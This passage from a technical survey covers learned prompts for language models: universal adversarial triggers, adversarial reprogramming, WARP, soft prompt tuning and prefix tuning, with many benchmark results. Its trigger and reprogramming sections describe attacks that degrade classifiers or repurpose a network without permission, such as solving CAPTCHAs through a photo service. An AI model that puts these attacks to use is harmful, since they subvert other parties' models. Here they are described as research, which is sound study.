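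Triggers and learned prompts both depend on the model used to find them. *Can discrete information extraction prompts generalize across language models?* reports that AutoPrompt's strings lose accuracy on other models. Searching with several models produced prompts that transferred well, contained more real English words and depended less on word order.

A model's vulnerability to triggers also depends on how it was adapted. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring the Universal Vulnerability of Prompt-based Learning Paradigm*, searched for triggers on pre-trained language models, using only plain text. The triggers severely reduced the accuracy of models later fine-tuned from these with prompts, but conventionally fine-tuned models were not vulnerable to them. Prompt-based models keep using the pre-trained model's word predictions, so they seem to inherit its weaknesses along with its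 abilities.

### Adversarial reprogramming

Some research on attacks, like research on learned prompts, aimed to get correct answers on a new task. In adversarial reprogramming, a learned change to the input makes a fixed network perform a task it was not trained for. In *Adversarial Reprogramming of Neural Networks*, Elsayed, Goodfellow and Sohl-Dickstein (2018) did this with six image classifiers trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories.

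One new task was to count the white squares in a small image. Elsayed and colleagues placed the image at the center of a larger one and used gradient descent to train the pixels of the surrounding frame, which was the same for every input. They assigned the first ten ImageNet categories to the numbers one to ten, so the answer "white shark" meant three squares and "ostrich" meant ten. For a network f, the method needs a function h_in that prepares the input and a function h_out that translates the answer, such that h_out(f(h_in(x))) is the correct answer for x.

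The networks counted squares with 97.6 to 99.99 percent accuracy. With other frames, they correctly classified 95.0 to 97.5 percent of handwritten digits in a test set and 58.6 to 69.1 percent of small photographs from ten categories. Accuracy on the digits stayed at about 97 percent when Elsayed and colleagues shuffled the pixels of every digit in the same way, so the digits did not need to look like anything in ImageNet.

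Whether the original network had been trained mattered more. Five of six networks with random weights reached at most 45.4 percent accuracy on the digits, although the sixth reached 93.3 percent. Elsayed and colleagues could not tell whether the random networks lacked the necessary structure or just made the frame harder to optimize.

They also explained why reprogramming requires more of a network than an ordinary attack does. Suppose a model is linear, with output a · x + b · p for input x and program p. The program then adds the same amount to the output for every input. This can push the model toward one answer, which is all a universal trigger needs to do, but it can't change how the model processes x. Reprogramming therefore requires a network in which the program and the input interact. Attention provides one such interaction in a transformer.

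Elsayed and colleagues called this an attack because the person doing it might not have the right to use the network that way. Someone could make a company's photo service solve the image puzzles that keep out automated accounts. The network's owner can use the same procedure to adapt it with little computation. In *Neural Network Reprogrammability*, Ye, Cai and colleagues (2025) group reprogramming, prompt tuning and hand-written prompts together, arguing that all three exploit the same sensitivity to inputs as adversarial attacks.

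Text was difficult because words, unlike pixels, cannot change by small amounts. In *Adversarial Reprogramming of Text Classification Neural Networks*, Neekhara, Hussain and colleagues (2018) got around this by learning a table that replaces each token of the new task's input with one from the classifier's vocabulary, chosen according to the neighboring tokens. They also devised a version for attackers who can see only the classifier's answers, not its gradients.

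### WARP

*WARP* (Hambardzumyan, Khachatrian and May, 2021) applied reprogramming to word embeddings. It places trainable vectors before, between and after the input sentences, as the frame surrounds the image in image reprogramming, and leaves the input's own embeddings unchanged. It also replaces the label tokens with one trainable vector v for each label. If h is the vector that frozen RoBERTa computes at the blank, just before its last matrix, a label's probability is proportional to exp(v · h). The method trains both sets by gradient descent, without searching over tokens.

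WARP scored 81.6 on GLUE, a set of nine English language-understanding tasks, with fewer than 25,000 trainable numbers per task. This beat every leaderboard entry with up to 25 million. But the adapter entry it beat, at 80.2, used BERT, a weaker model. Hambardzumyan and colleagues also compared methods on RoBERTa alone, using development data from eight of the tasks:

| Method | Average score | SST-2 accuracy |
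|---|---|---|
| WARP without prompt vectors | 72.4 | 89.8 |
| WARP with 1 prompt vector | 78.8 | 93.8 |
| WARP with 20 prompt vectors | 84.8 | 96.0 |
| Adapters | 88.3 | 96.3 |
| Full fine-tuning | 88.9 | 96.4 |

The first row shows results from training only the label vectors, so the 12.4-point rise to the third row comes from the prompt. Adapters still did better on average on the same model. WARP's single prompt vector beat AutoPrompt's best SST-2 result of 91.2 percent on the same data. Much of WARP's performance there came from its trained label vectors, which reached 89.8 percent without a prompt. AutoPrompt has no equivalent because it takes its answers from the model's own word probabilities.

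### Whether unreadable text is a sign of an attack

AutoPrompt's strings look like the early triggers, but many unreadable prompts are harmless, so nonsense is not a reliable warning sign. *Unnatural language processing* (2023) gives the example of "[X] Antarctica = sequelsStationrough [Y]", where X is a place and Y is the blank. With the language model OPT-1.3b, this prompt retrieved a place's continent better than "[X] belongs to the continent of [Y]".

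Attacks can also be fairly readable. Song, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification*, searched over a text generator's inputs instead of over tokens, so every candidate was text the generator would write. They excluded sentiment words, as Wallace and colleagues had. The phrase "the accident forced the empty windows shut down" cut a classifier's accuracy on positive reviews from 89.0 to 27.0 percent. A nonsense trigger of the same length was more effective, cutting accuracy to 15.5 percent.

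In one study, human raters judged texts with the new triggers to be natural 44 percent of the time, compared with 23 percent for texts with the older kind of trigger and 83 percent for unaltered text. A filter for odd wording would thus catch many attacks, but it would miss some and flag some genuine text.

Arockiaraj, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers*, kept the token search but added a filter for common grammatical patterns and a penalty for text that GPT-2 finds improbable. They report that accuracy on positive reviews fell from 91 percent to as low as 4 percent. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because they did not exclude sentiment words. One of their triggers is "irredeemably disgusting garbage", and a person who read that before a favorable review might also hesitate to call the whole text positive. Even "bad bad bad" lowered accuracy to 38 percent.

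Atanasova and colleagues treated meaning more carefully, penalizing triggers that changed a claim's meaning. They then had a language model write new, well-formed claims containing the triggers. A fact-checking model did 23.8 percent worse on these than on the original claims, according to *Accountable and Explainable Methods for Complex Reasoning over Text*.

Optimized strings can also steer the instruction-tuned models behind chat assistants. *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models* (Melamed, McCabe and Huang, 2025) found that a small subset of a model's activations clearly separates such strings from natural language. A detector built on this could show that a string probably came from an optimizer, but not what the string was optimized to do. It might also flag harmless prompts, because *Unnatural language processing* found similarly deep differences in how models process machine-generated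 prompts for factual questions. Distinguishing an attack from a useful prompt therefore requires checking what the string makes the model do.

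## Soft prompts at the input layer

Soft prompts need no search over tokens, because gradient descent can adjust their vectors directly. In the spring of 2021, four research groups published methods for training such vectors. The simplest of these, prompt tuning, matched full fine-tuning on a model with 11 billion weights, but it often performed much worse in later studies of other models.

### From tokens to vectors

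The embeddings of an input with n tokens form a matrix X with n rows and e columns, where e is the length of an embedding. A soft prompt is a second matrix P with p rows of the same width. Placing P before X gives a matrix [P; X] with p + n rows, which the model processes like any other embedded text. Each step of gradient descent updates P and nothing else:

P ← P − η∇L(P)

In the invented example used earlier for AutoPrompt, the current token's embedding was (0.2, 0.1) and the gradient of the log probability was (1.0, −0.5). The nearer of the two candidate tokens was 0.73 away, far enough for the straight-line estimate to be inaccurate. With a step size of 0.1, a soft prompt vector would move only 0.11, to (0.3, 0.05), and training would compute a new gradient at that point.

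Soft prompts are tiny compared with the models they are used with. In T5-XXL, the largest T5 model, each embedding has 4,096 numbers, so a prompt of five vectors has 20,480 trainable parameters. The model has 11 billion parameters, about 540,000 times as many. At four bytes per number, the prompt takes up about 80 kilobytes, while Lester and colleagues give the size of each fine-tuned copy of T5-XXL as 42 gibibytes. One copy of the frozen model can also process a batch in which every example has a prompt for a different task.

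Training a soft prompt takes more computation than its size suggests, because backpropagation still has to run through all the frozen layers. It saves memory because the optimizer stores no state for the frozen weights. In *Scaling Down to Scale Up*, Lialin, Deshpande and colleagues (2023) measured 30.2 gigabytes of memory for prompt tuning on the 11-billion-weight T5 and 104.9 for full fine-tuning. But the soft prompt also slows the trained model by adding positions to every input. In the same tests, the model with a soft prompt processed text at 64 percent of the speed of the fully fine-tuned model.

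### Four methods from 2021

OptiPrompt is the most direct successor to AutoPrompt. Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021), in *Factual Probing Is [MASK]*, replaced AutoPrompt's trigger tokens with five or ten trainable vectors between the subject of a fact and the blank. They kept BERT frozen and trained the vectors on 800 facts per relation, using another 200 for development. The vectors can start from random values or from a hand-written template. For example, the template "[subject] is ___ citizen" gives two vectors, one before the blank that starts as the embedding of "is" and one after it that starts as the embedding of "citizen".

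Zhong and colleagues compared OptiPrompt with AutoPrompt on LAMA, the benchmark of factual statements. AutoPrompt's published five-token prompts scored 42.2 percent. OptiPrompt scored 47.6 percent when it started from five random vectors and 48.6 percent when it started from the hand-written templates. But on the two relations between countries and their capitals, OptiPrompt scored at most 60.7 percent, below the 68.0 percent of the hand-written templates. Zhong and colleagues suspect that very few prompts work well for these relations and that gradient descent has trouble finding them. Their control experiments also showed that part of the overall gain came from patterns in the training facts.

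Qin and Eisner submitted *Learning How to Ask* (2021) in November 2020, before the other three papers appeared. They start from existing prompts and adjust the embedding of each word. For example, the prompt "x performed until his death in y" suits the singer Cab Calloway but not the painter Mary Cassatt. Training can weaken the parts of the embeddings for "performed" and "his" that imply the wrong occupation and gender, a finer adjustment than any choice of real words allows.

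Their method also combines several prompts for each relation. If w(t) is the weight of prompt t, and the weights sum to one, the probability of an answer y for a subject x is

Pr(y | x) = Σₜ w(t) Pr(y | t, x)

Training adjusts the weights and the vectors together. A further variant also adds a small trainable change to the prompt's activations at every layer. For a six-word prompt on the smaller BERT, this raises the number of trainable parameters from 4,608 to 59,904.

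Most of the improvement came from adjusting the vectors. With the larger BERT on LAMA, adjusting only the weights raised precision from 39.4 to 40.0 percent, adjusting only the vectors raised it to 50.7, and adjusting both raised it to 51.0. The starting words mattered little. On the smaller BERT, prompts that started from random vectors reached 48.1 percent, and those that started from text mined from Wikipedia reached 50.7. Changes at every layer usually helped slightly but hurt RoBERTa substantially.

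P-tuning, the method in *GPT Understands, Too*, can place vectors anywhere in a template. For BERT on LAMA, the template has three vectors before the subject, three between the subject and the blank, and three after the blank. Liu, Zheng and colleagues worried that vectors with random starting values would get stuck in poor solutions, and thought the vectors in a prompt should depend on one another. They therefore used a small recurrent network to generate all the vectors during training. After training, only the network's output is needed.

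P-tuning worked especially well for frozen GPT-style models on LAMA. The largest GPT-2 scored 54.4 percent with P-tuning, compared with 44.9 after full fine-tuning. MegatronLM, which has 11 billion weights, scored 64.2 percent with P-tuning, up from 23.1 with hand-written prompts. Liu, Zheng and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may make a model forget facts, which P-tuning avoids by leaving the weights unchanged.

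For SuperGLUE, however, P-tuning trained the model's weights together with the prompt, so these results are not evidence about frozen models. A medium-sized GPT-2 averaged 75.6 on seven of the tasks, up from 63.1 with standard fine-tuning. But fine-tuning it with a hand-written prompt already gave 74.9, so the trained vectors added 0.7 points. Across the four models in this comparison, they added between 0.2 and 1.5 points. P-tuning also kept some ordinary "anchor" tokens in its templates, and one of them, a question mark, made a large difference on RTE.

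Prompt tuning drops most of these additions. Lester and colleagues put vectors before the input, leave the input unchanged and train only the vectors. Unlike WARP, the method based on adversarial reprogramming, prompt tuning has no trained output vectors, so the model can produce answers of any length.

| Method | Position of the vectors | What training changes | LAMA score with the smaller BERT |
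|---|---|---|---|
| OptiPrompt | Between subject and blank, or in place of a template's words | The vectors | 48.6 |
| Qin and Eisner's mixtures | In place of the words of several prompts | The vectors and the weight of each prompt, sometimes activations at every layer | 50.7 |
| P-tuning | Anywhere in a template, sometimes beside ordinary tokens | The vectors, and for SuperGLUE the whole model | 48.3 |
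| Prompt tuning | Before the input | The vectors | Not tested |

### Prompt tuning and model size

Lester and colleagues tested prompt tuning on five sizes of T5, from Small, with 77 million weights, to XXL. For each SuperGLUE task they trained a separate prompt of 100 vectors, or 409,600 numbers for XXL. Training ran for 30,000 steps with 32 examples per step. They compared the results with full fine-tuning on each task separately and with a stronger baseline, full fine-tuning on all the tasks together.

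Prompt tuning did clearly worse than full fine-tuning on small models, but the gap narrowed as the models grew. On the largest model, XXL, with 11 billion weights, it matched the stronger version of full fine-tuning with over 20,000 times fewer parameters per task. Five separately trained sets of prompts for XXL averaged 90.5 on SuperGLUE's development data. These scores may be slightly high, because the same data determined when to stop training.

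T5-Large, with 783 million weights and a soft prompt, beat the full GPT-3, which is over 220 times larger and had a few-shot prompt. T5-Small matched a version of GPT-3 more than 16 times its size.

GPT-3 had only 32 examples per task, though, while the soft prompts were trained on full datasets, which ranged from 250 examples to more than 100,000. Part of the advantage of a soft prompt is that it can draw on far more examples than fit in a context window. When Lester and colleagues tested T5 with GPT-3's hand-written prompts, it did far worse than GPT-3 models of similar size, so T5 was not simply better at following prompts.

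### Length, starting values and pre-training

Lester and colleagues then varied one setting at a time. Most model sizes needed more than one prompt vector, though T5-XXL did well even with one. Performance improved considerably up to about 20 vectors and only slightly beyond that, and using more than 100 seemed to make the larger models slightly worse.

"The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning" compared three sets of starting values for the soft prompt: random numbers between −0.5 and 0.5, the embeddings of common tokens, and the embeddings of the task's possible answers, with common tokens filling any remaining positions. Starting from the answers worked best. The differences were large for small models and disappeared at the XXL size.

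T5's original training prepared it poorly for prompt tuning. The model was trained to fill in missing stretches of text, with a special marker replacing each stretch in the input and preceding it in the output. T5 had therefore never produced ordinary text without markers. Full fine-tuning easily removes this tendency, but Lester and colleagues suspected that a prompt alone could not, because it leaves the decoder's weights unchanged.

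To fix this, they trained T5 to continue ordinary text for up to 100,000 more steps, 10 percent as many as in its original training. They did this once, then used the same frozen model for every task. Their main results therefore come from models whose weights were adapted for prompting in general, though not for any particular task.

Without this extra training, the Base, Large and XL models did worse than Small. On many tasks they scored zero because they never produced a valid answer. They either copied part of the input or returned nothing. Three runs with different random seeds gave similar results, so bad luck does not explain the failure. XXL again did well with or without the extra training.

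### Transfer to new domains

A prompt has few parameters with which to memorize the quirks of a dataset, so it might work better than full fine-tuning on unfamiliar text. To test this, Lester and colleagues used both methods to train on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, and evaluated them on six other question-answering datasets without further training. The table gives F1 scores, which include partial credit for answers that overlap with the correct one.

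| Test data | Kind of text | Full fine-tuning | Prompt tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | Wikipedia | 94.9 | 94.8 |
| TextbookQA | Textbooks | 54.3 | 66.8 |
| BioASQ | Biomedical | 77.9 | 79.1 |
| RACE | Exams | 59.8 | 60.7 |
| RE | Wikipedia | 88.4 | 88.8 |
| DuoRC | Movies | 68.9 | 67.7 |
| DROP | Wikipedia | 68.9 | 67.1 |

Prompt tuning did better on four of the six new datasets and was 2.0 points ahead on average. That lead comes from TextbookQA, and on the other five datasets prompt tuning was 0.1 points behind on average. Lester and colleagues point out that its gains were larger where the text differed more from SQuAD's. However, it was behind on DuoRC, whose texts are about movies.

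They also tested transfer between two paraphrase tasks, QQP (question pairs from Quora) and MRPC (sentence pairs from news articles). After training on QQP, prompt tuning scored 76.3 percent on MRPC, compared with 73.1 percent for full fine-tuning. In the other direction, prompt tuning was 0.5 points ahead in accuracy but 1.2 points behind in F1. These results fit the idea that full fine-tuning learns more of the peculiarities of its training data, though prompt tuning's advantage is neither large nor consistent.

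*Zero-Shot Cross-Lingual Transfer using Prefix-Based Adaptation* (2025) tested how well Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B could do tasks in other languages after learning them from English examples. Prefix tuning, which trains vectors at every layer, beat LoRA by up to 4 to 6 percent with about the same number of trainable parameters. LoRA also leaves the original weights unchanged, so freezing the model cannot be the whole reason for better transfer.

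### Prompt ensembles

Combining the answers of several models trained on the same task usually improves accuracy. With full fine-tuning, this requires several complete copies of the model, but soft prompts can share one. Lester and colleagues trained five prompts for each SuperGLUE task on T5-XXL and took a majority vote among the answers, which raised the average score from 90.5 to 91.3. Picking the best single prompt for each task would have given 91.0.

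To run such an ensemble, the model processes five copies of the input in one batch, each with a different prompt. Computation still grows with the number of prompts, but the memory needed for the model's weights does not.

### Whether scale closes the gap

Some of the researchers behind P-tuning soon confirmed that prompts at the input layer need a large model. Liu, Ji and colleagues (2021), in *P-Tuning v2*, compared them with full fine-tuning and with their own new method, which trains vectors at every layer. These are the accuracies on BoolQ, the SuperGLUE task that consists of yes-or-no questions about a passage:

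| Model | Weights | Full fine-tuning | Vectors at the input | Vectors at every layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | 335 million | 77.7 | 67.2 | 75.8 |
| RoBERTa-large | 355 million | 86.9 | 62.3 | 84.8 |
| GLM | 2 billion | 88.3 | 79.7 | 87.0 |
| GLM | 10 billion | 88.7 | 88.8 | 88.8 |

Always answering "yes" would score 62.2 percent, so the input-layer prompt for RoBERTa-large had apparently learned nothing useful. The gap with full fine-tuning disappeared at 10 billion weights, as it did for T5. Vectors at every layer came close to full fine-tuning at all four sizes, so they can nearly close the gap without a large model.

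Liu, Ji and colleagues give two reasons for the difference. Vectors at every layer provide more trainable parameters, between 0.1 and 3 percent of the model's total, and those in later layers affect the output more directly. In line with the second reason, vectors in only the last 8 of BERT-large's 24 layers did almost as well on RTE as vectors in all of them. P-Tuning v2 also trains a new output layer for each task. The best number of vectors varied from under 20 for simple classification to around 100 for harder tasks.

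Input-layer prompts did worst on tasks that require a label for every token. On SQuAD, BERT-large had to mark where the answer begins and ends in the passage. It scored 8.5 F1 with an input-layer prompt, 86.0 with vectors at every layer and 91.1 with full fine-tuning. But prompt tuning reached 94.8 on the same dataset with T5-XXL, which is over 30 times larger and writes out its answer as text. A soft prompt can therefore work for this task, but it is unclear how much of the improvement comes from model size and how much from the answer format.

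Prompt tuning also does poorly on small models in later comparisons. *Efficient and Effective Prompt Tuning via Prompt Decomposition and Compressed Outer Product* (2025) lists a SuperGLUE average of 62.47 for prompt tuning on T5-Small and 69.58 for full fine-tuning.

Other studies also had trouble getting prompt tuning to work on larger models. Lialin and colleagues compared 14 methods on T5, using short training runs and little adjustment of settings. Prompt tuning averaged 8.97 on the model with 0.7 billion weights and 8.38 on the one with 3 billion, against 67.22 and 74.83 for full fine-tuning. It never did better than giving the same answer every time. They attribute this to slow convergence and found that results on these two models depended heavily on the random seed. They give no score for prompt tuning at 11 billion weights, the size at which Lester and colleagues found it competitive.

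Belanec, Pecher and colleagues (2025), in *PEFT-Bench*, obtained similarly poor results with prompt tuning on a newer model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Prompt tuning averaged 50.0 across 27 datasets, compared with 80.1 for LoRA. On 21 of the datasets, it scored lower than the model did without additional training.

If a soft prompt makes a model perform worse, it probably wasn't trained well. Belanec and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.00005 for every method, whereas Lester and colleagues chose 0.3 after 40 trial runs. The two groups used different optimizers, so the numbers are not strictly comparable, but a 6,000-fold difference could easily leave a prompt undertrained. A lack of parameters is a less likely explanation, because BitFit, which trains only the offsets that a network adds after multiplying by its matrices, averaged 75.3 with less than half as many trainable parameters as the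 soft prompt. Belanec and colleagues say that soft prompts would probably need settings chosen separately for each dataset.

The gap is much smaller in some other tests. *LoRA-PAR* (2025) compares methods on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. LLaMA-2-7B's accuracy is 13.3 percent before training. After two passes through the training data, it is 26.31 percent with prompt tuning and 31.86 percent with LoRA.

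Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Soft Prompt Tuning via Structural Evolution*, tested five models with 2 to 14 billion weights. Plain soft prompts scored lower than prefix tuning on GSM8K at every size, with 14.2 against 17.8 percent for the smallest model and 72.0 against 74.8 percent for the largest. But they trained on ten examples per task and tested on 100, so the 2.8-point difference for the largest model is about three questions. They did not test full fine-tuning, so their results can't show whether soft prompts close the gap with it as models grow.

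These later studies don't refute the original result, because none of them repeats its conditions: a model of at least 10 billion weights, long training with carefully chosen settings, and full fine-tuning for comparison. But they suggest that size alone is not enough, since an 8-billion-weight model from 2024 did far worse with a soft prompt than T5-XXL did in 2021, and the most obvious difference is the training settings.

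This sensitivity is a practical disadvantage when other methods need little adjustment. In tests by Lialin and colleagues, only LoRA and one type of adapter consistently matched full fine-tuning with little or no adjustment. *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026) also favors LoRA for its balance of accuracy and efficiency, and notes that LoRA's added matrices can be enlarged to increase its capacity as more computing power becomes available.

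## Prefix tuning: trained vectors at every layer

Prefix tuning trains vectors for a few extra positions at every layer of a frozen model, whereas prompt tuning trains them only at the input. Li and Liang published the method in January 2021, about three months before prompt tuning appeared, and designed it for tasks in which a model writes text. In one of these tasks, the model turns a small table, such as "name: Starbucks | type: coffee shop", into a sentence like "Starbucks serves coffee."

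Li and Liang observed that context can steer a model. After "Barack", for example, "Obama" becomes a much more probable next word. So they looked for a context that would steer the model through an entire task, influencing both what it extracts from the table and which words it writes.

### How a prefix works

A transformer normally computes the activations at a position from the token there and the activations at other positions. Prefix tuning puts a few imaginary positions before the input. These have no tokens, and the model computes nothing for them. Their activations come from a trained matrix P, which has one row per imaginary position, and each row holds a key and a value for every layer. Let hᵢ stand for all the activations at position i, zᵢ for the token there and LM for the frozen model. In an autoregressive model,

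hᵢ = row i of P, if position i is in the prefix

hᵢ = LM(zᵢ, h₁, …, hᵢ₋₁), otherwise

At each layer, later positions attend to the prefix's keys and values, so the prefix affects the activations of both the table and the sentence that follows it.

Each training step runs the model on the prefix, a table and a reference sentence. The loss covers only the sentence's tokens, and gradient descent updates only P. An encoder-decoder model such as BART gets two prefixes, one for the encoder and one for the decoder.

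The prefix is small. GPT-2 Medium has 24 layers, and its keys and values have 1,024 numbers each. Li and Liang used five positions for E2E, a set of about 50,000 restaurant descriptions, so the count is

5 positions × 24 layers × 2 vectors × 1,024 numbers = 245,760 parameters

They round this to 250,000, which is about 0.07 percent of the model's 345 million weights. At four bytes per number, the prefix takes up just under a megabyte and the model about 1.4 gigabytes.

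### Stabilizing the training

Updating P directly slightly lowered the scores and made training unstable, with results that depended heavily on the learning rate and the starting values. Li and Liang therefore trained a shorter vector for each position (512 numbers in the table tasks) and a feed-forward network that expands it into a full row of P, which has 49,152 numbers. After training, they kept the resulting P and discarded the network.

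The discarded network is much larger than the prefix. If its hidden layer also has 512 units, its last matrix alone contains about 25 million numbers, roughly 100 times as many as P. So 250,000 is the number of parameters that have to be stored, and training involves far more.

Later studies found that the network is not always necessary. In P-Tuning v2, Liu and colleagues found that it consistently improved results on RTE but helped little or not at all on BoolQ. In *Cartridges*, Eyuboglu, Ehrlich and colleagues (2025) trained prefixes without the network and got stable results by starting from the keys and values of real tokens. On questions about patient records, accuracy was 29.9 percent when the prefix started from random vectors, 51.3 percent when it started from the keys and values of random tokens, and 55.3 percent when it started from the keys and values of the records' first tokens.

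### Results on tables and summaries

Li and Liang compared prefix tuning with full fine-tuning on three table-to-text datasets. WebNLG has facts from 14 categories, five of which appear only in the test data, and DART draws on tables from many subjects. The scores are BLEU, on a scale of 0 to 100, which measures how closely the words and short phrases in the output match those in human-written reference texts.

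| Test data | GPT-2 Medium, full fine-tuning | GPT-2 Medium, prefix | GPT-2 Large, full fine-tuning | GPT-2 Large, prefix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E2E | 68.2 | 69.7 | 68.5 | 70.3 |
| WebNLG, all | 46.5 | 55.1 | 55.5 | 56.3 |
| WebNLG, familiar categories | 64.2 | 62.9 | 65.3 | 63.4 |
| WebNLG, new categories | 27.7 | 45.6 | 43.1 | 47.7 |
| DART | 46.2 | 46.4 | 47.0 | 46.7 |

The two methods perform similarly on E2E and DART. Prefix tuning's large lead on WebNLG with GPT-2 Medium comes entirely from categories not seen in training, since it does slightly worse on the categories seen in training.

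Prefix tuning did worse on XSUM, where BART writes short summaries of BBC news articles. Full fine-tuning scored 37.25 on ROUGE-L, which is based on the longest series of words that a summary shares with the reference in the same order. A prefix with 2 percent as many parameters as the model scored 36.05, and one with 0.1 percent scored 35.05. Li and Liang point out that XSUM has four times as many examples as the table datasets, and its articles are on average 17 times as long as the tables. Summarizing may also be harder because the model has to identify the main content of an article. Their experiments do not show which of these differences explains the lower scores.

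Prefix tuning overtook full fine-tuning on XSUM when the training and test articles covered different topics. After training on news articles and testing on sports articles, prefix tuning scored 31.51 and full fine-tuning scored 30.26. When the models were trained on world, UK and business news and tested on other news, prefix tuning scored 31.47 and full fine-tuning scored 31.15.

On unfamiliar WebNLG categories, prefix tuning tended to leave facts out, while full fine-tuning tended to get them wrong. In one input, the footballer Alaa Abdul-Zahra belongs to two clubs, one of which Amar Osim manages. The prefix model omitted the other club, and the fine-tuned model wrote that Abdul-Zahra was the manager. Adapters generalized to new categories about as well as prefixes, so the benefit may come from leaving the original weights unchanged. Li and Liang regard the reason as an open question.

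### Small training sets

Prefix tuning also did better than full fine-tuning when data were scarce. Li and Liang drew random sets of 50, 100, 200 and 500 examples, with five sets of each size, and trained on each set twice. Prefix tuning scored 2.9 BLEU higher on average, and its lead shrank as the sets grew. When describing a coffee shop with average customer ratings, the models fine-tuned on 100 and 200 examples wrote that the ratings were low, an error the prefix models trained on the same number of examples did not make.

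Starting the prefix from random values gave poor and erratic results in these tests. Starting from the model's activations for real words worked much better, even for an irrelevant word such as "elephant". A relevant word such as "summarization" worked slightly better still.

Later classification experiments had the opposite result. *LoRA* includes tests with GPT-3 on MNLI, the inference dataset with three labels. After training on 100 examples, vectors at every layer reached 48.3 percent accuracy, compared with 60.2 percent for full fine-tuning. The difference was still 3.0 points with 10,000 examples and disappeared only with the full 392,000.

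In *PrefixMemory-Tuning*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained two chat models on a single example per class. Prefix tuning did worse than full fine-tuning on all three classification tasks with both models. In classifying encyclopedia entries, LLaMA2-7B-Chat scored 61.3 percent with prefix tuning and 92.6 percent with full fine-tuning. Prefix tuning is therefore not always a safe choice for small datasets. The disagreement may come from the task, the model or the starting values, and no experiment described here varies them one at a time.

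### Expressive power

Li and Liang rank full prefixes as the most expressive, followed by trained input vectors and then discrete prompts. A prefix can reproduce any soft prompt placed at the start of an autoregressive model's input. The soft prompt's positions cannot attend to the text that follows, so their keys and values are the same for every input and can be computed once and stored as a prefix. A soft prompt generally cannot reproduce a prefix, because its keys and values at layer 12, for example, are limited to what the first 11 layers can produce from the input vectors, while a prefix can set them to anything.

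To measure the difference in practice, Li and Liang trained several variants on E2E with GPT-2 Medium:

| Trained vectors | Number of positions | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Input layer only | 1 | 48.1 |
| Input layer only | 10 | 62.2 |
| Input layer only | 20 | 61.9 |
| Every layer, between table and sentence | 1 | 67.9 |
| Every layer, between table and sentence | 20 | 66.7 |
| Every layer, before the table | 5 | 69.7 |

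Training only the input vectors lowered the score by at least 7.5 points, and 20 vectors did no better than 10. Vectors at every layer worked well even at a single position. They did slightly worse when placed between the table and the sentence than before the table, probably because they could no longer affect how the model processed the table.

Scores rose with prefix length up to about 10 positions for tables and 200 for summaries, then fell slightly. Prefixes longer than this fitted the training data better but did worse on test data, a sign of overfitting.

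Li and Liang also treat the result for input vectors as an upper bound on discrete prompts. The bound holds for the best possible input vectors, but gradient descent may not have found them, so a discrete prompt that scored above 62.2 would not contradict the ordering.

A recent comparison on one frozen model gave the same ranking. In *Not All Drift Is a Mechanism*, Aleksandrov, Bashirov and colleagues (2026) adapted Gemma 2 2B, a small instruction-tuned model, to label online comments. F1 was 0.678 with an optimized text instruction, 0.777 with prompt tuning and 0.805 with prefix tuning. The search for the instruction covered only natural language, so the first score is weak evidence of what an arbitrary token string could achieve.

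### Why input vectors sufficed for T5-XXL

These results seem to conflict with those of Lester and colleagues, who matched full fine-tuning on SuperGLUE by training only input vectors. Model size probably explains part of the difference. Their largest model, T5-XXL, is about 32 times the size of GPT-2 Medium, and the gap between input-layer and every-layer vectors on BoolQ also closed as models grew.

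But size cannot be the whole explanation. GPT-3 is about 16 times larger than T5-XXL, and *LoRA* gives these scores for it:

| Task | Vectors at the input | Vectors at every layer | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI, accuracy | 88.6 | 89.5 | 89.5 |
| WikiSQL, accuracy | 63.1 | 70.1 | 73.8 |
| SAMSum, ROUGE-L | 40.5 | 43.5 | 44.5 |

On MNLI, where the model only has to choose one of three labels, input vectors did almost as well as vectors at every layer. The gap was much larger on WikiSQL, where the model has to turn a question into a database query, and on SAMSum, where it has to summarize a conversation. Most SuperGLUE tasks also have a few fixed answers, while Li and Liang's tasks require whole sentences. Input vectors may be enough to steer a large model toward the right label but not to control a longer output.

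Even among classification tasks, the gap varies. On COPA, the SuperGLUE task about causes and effects, Liu and colleagues got 92.0 percent from input vectors and 91.0 percent from vectors at every layer, using a 2-billion-weight GLM model. On CB, a small inference task, the same model scored 76.4 and 96.4 percent, respectively.

The type of model may also matter. Attention in T5's encoder runs in both directions, so the activations at a soft prompt's positions change with the input. Lester and colleagues consider this an advantage over prefix tuning, which keeps those activations fixed. Li and Liang's ordering does not strictly apply to T5, because a fixed prefix cannot reproduce activations that vary with the input. Lester and colleagues compared the two methods' parameter counts on T5 but not their accuracy, so the size of this effect is unknown.

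### Serving many tasks from one model

As with soft prompts, one stored model can serve many tasks, each with its prefix in a small file, and process requests for different tasks in one batch. The same arrangement works for individual users. Li and Liang suggest training a separate prefix on each person's data, so that no one's data influence anyone else's results. The operator can add a user by adding a file and remove one by deleting it. For a million users of GPT-2 Medium, five-position prefixes would take up about 1 terabyte, while separate fine-tuned models would take up about 1,400 terabytes.

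A graphics processor is most efficient when it handles many requests together, which is simple only if they all use the same weights. Fully fine-tuned models have different weights, so requests for different models need separate batches. With prefixes, the server can process different users' requests in one batch by putting each user's keys and values in front of that user's request and running the rest of the computation as usual.

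Li and Liang thought that other kinds of lightweight fine-tuning could not do this, but LoRA can in some cases. LoRA normally adds its small matrices to the model's weights before use, which avoids any slowdown but makes mixed batches difficult. An operator can instead keep the matrices separate and choose a set for each request, which is somewhat slower. LoRA files are also small. *LoRA* puts the storage for 100 adapted versions of GPT-3 at about 354 gigabytes, only slightly more than one full copy.

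Prefixes still have a practical advantage in existing software. A model server already stores the keys and values of each user's earlier text in a KV cache to avoid recomputing them for every new token. Eyuboglu and colleagues note that a server can load a trained prefix into this cache with little modification, while serving LoRA efficiently to many users requires special software. The main drawback of a prefix is that it takes up positions that could otherwise hold text.

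### Later use and modifications

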